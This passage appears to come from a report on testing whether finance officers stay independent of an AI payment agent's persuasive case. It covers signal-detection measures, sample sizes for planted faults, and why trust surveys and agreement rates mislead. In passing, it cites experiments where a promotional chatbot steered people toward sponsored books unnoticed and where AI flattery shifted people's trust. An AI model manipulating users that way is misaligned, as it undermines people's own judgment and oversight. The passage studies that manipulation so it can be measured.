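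| Judge-first | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.49 |

The AI's favourable case made the officer require much more doubt before refusing a request, but the officer was no worse at telling faulty requests from sound ones. The warning reversed about half of the increase in doubt required, so the officer caught 16 more faulty payments by being stricter, without getting better at telling the two apart. With the judge-first procedure, the officer refused exactly as many sound requests as with the warning but let through 19 fewer faulty ones, which requires a better ability to distinguish them. This result only illustrates the calculation, and the experiments on judging first give little reason to expect so large a gain.

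A stricter threshold can still be useful. Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for a given weighting of the two kinds of error. With nine sound requests for every faulty one, the officer who read only the AI's case was approving as if a faulty payment were about 1.1 times as bad as a needless refusal. The implied ratio was about 2.4 after the warning and about 4.5 for the unaided officer. If a faulty payment loses $48,000 and a needless refusal causes a day's delay, all three thresholds were far too lenient.

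If an officer catches all ten planted faults, H is 100% and z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also uses, adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, giving 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. The company should avoid combining officers' answers before calculating d′. Suppose one officer refuses 40% of faulty and 2% of sound requests, while a stricter colleague refuses 90% and 31%. Each has a d′ of about 1.8, but their combined answers give about 1.4. A statistical model that allows each officer a different threshold avoids this distortion.

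The formulas also assume that doubt varies as much among faulty requests as among sound ones. If it doesn't, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved. The company can check by asking officers how confident they are, then calculating how often a random faulty request raises more doubt than a random sound one. In *EduPanel*, this figure was 77%; chance would give 50%.

### How many faults to plant

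Suppose the company wants to know whether the warning really raises the share of faulty requests refused from 40% to 56%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

faults per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.44) ÷ (0.56 − 0.40)² ≈ 149

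The test therefore needs about 150 judgments of planted faults in each group, or 600 across the four groups. With 50 per group, it would miss a real difference of this size more than 60% of the time, and the warning could easily appear to have done nothing.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but one officer's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each officer sees ten planted faults and the correlation between any one officer's judgments is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 285 per group, which would take about 29 officers in each group. Several officers can judge the same planted request, so the company doesn't have to invent hundreds of different faults. But if it used too few, the results would apply only to those particular invoices.

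Officers may also catch more faults simply because they have become stricter, so the company must estimate F as precisely as H. To distinguish a d′ of 1.8 from one of 2.3, it would need about 750 judgments of sound requests per group as well as the 150 faults, and more once it allows for the similarity between judgments by the same officer. Few finance departments could manage this. A software vendor could run the test across many customers, but it has an interest in the result, so somebody else should plant the faults and do the analysis.

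### Measures that mislead

A short questionnaire asking officers how much they trust the agent may not be an adequate substitute for all this. The experiments on flattery and political persuasion suggest that people's trust in an AI can change without a change in its influence on them, and vice versa.

Asking officers whether the agent influenced them is no better. In the book experiment, people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot chose sponsored books at about three times the rate expected by chance, but only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. The medical journal's reviewers were confident that they could correct for a conflict of interest, but their scores did not change when they learned of one. People may even report being influenced by a notice they never saw. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate how much a disclaimer had influenced them on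 a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.40 for the kind of disclaimer rated most influential. This small exploratory survey suggests that a rating of 3 may not indicate any influence.

Asking officers to rate the agent's work can mislead in another way. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, so they often noticed errors. But they revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. A company that measured only disagreement with the agent would have missed how little the experts changed their own answers.

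Agreement rates are the easiest figures to collect, because the payment system already has them. If the agent recommends approval every time, the invented officer agrees with 94% of its recommendations after reading the agent's case, 90% after the warning and 88% with the judge-first procedure. Only the judge-first procedure improved the officer's ability to tell a faulty payment from a sound one, but a manager looking at these figures would think the warning had made most of the difference.
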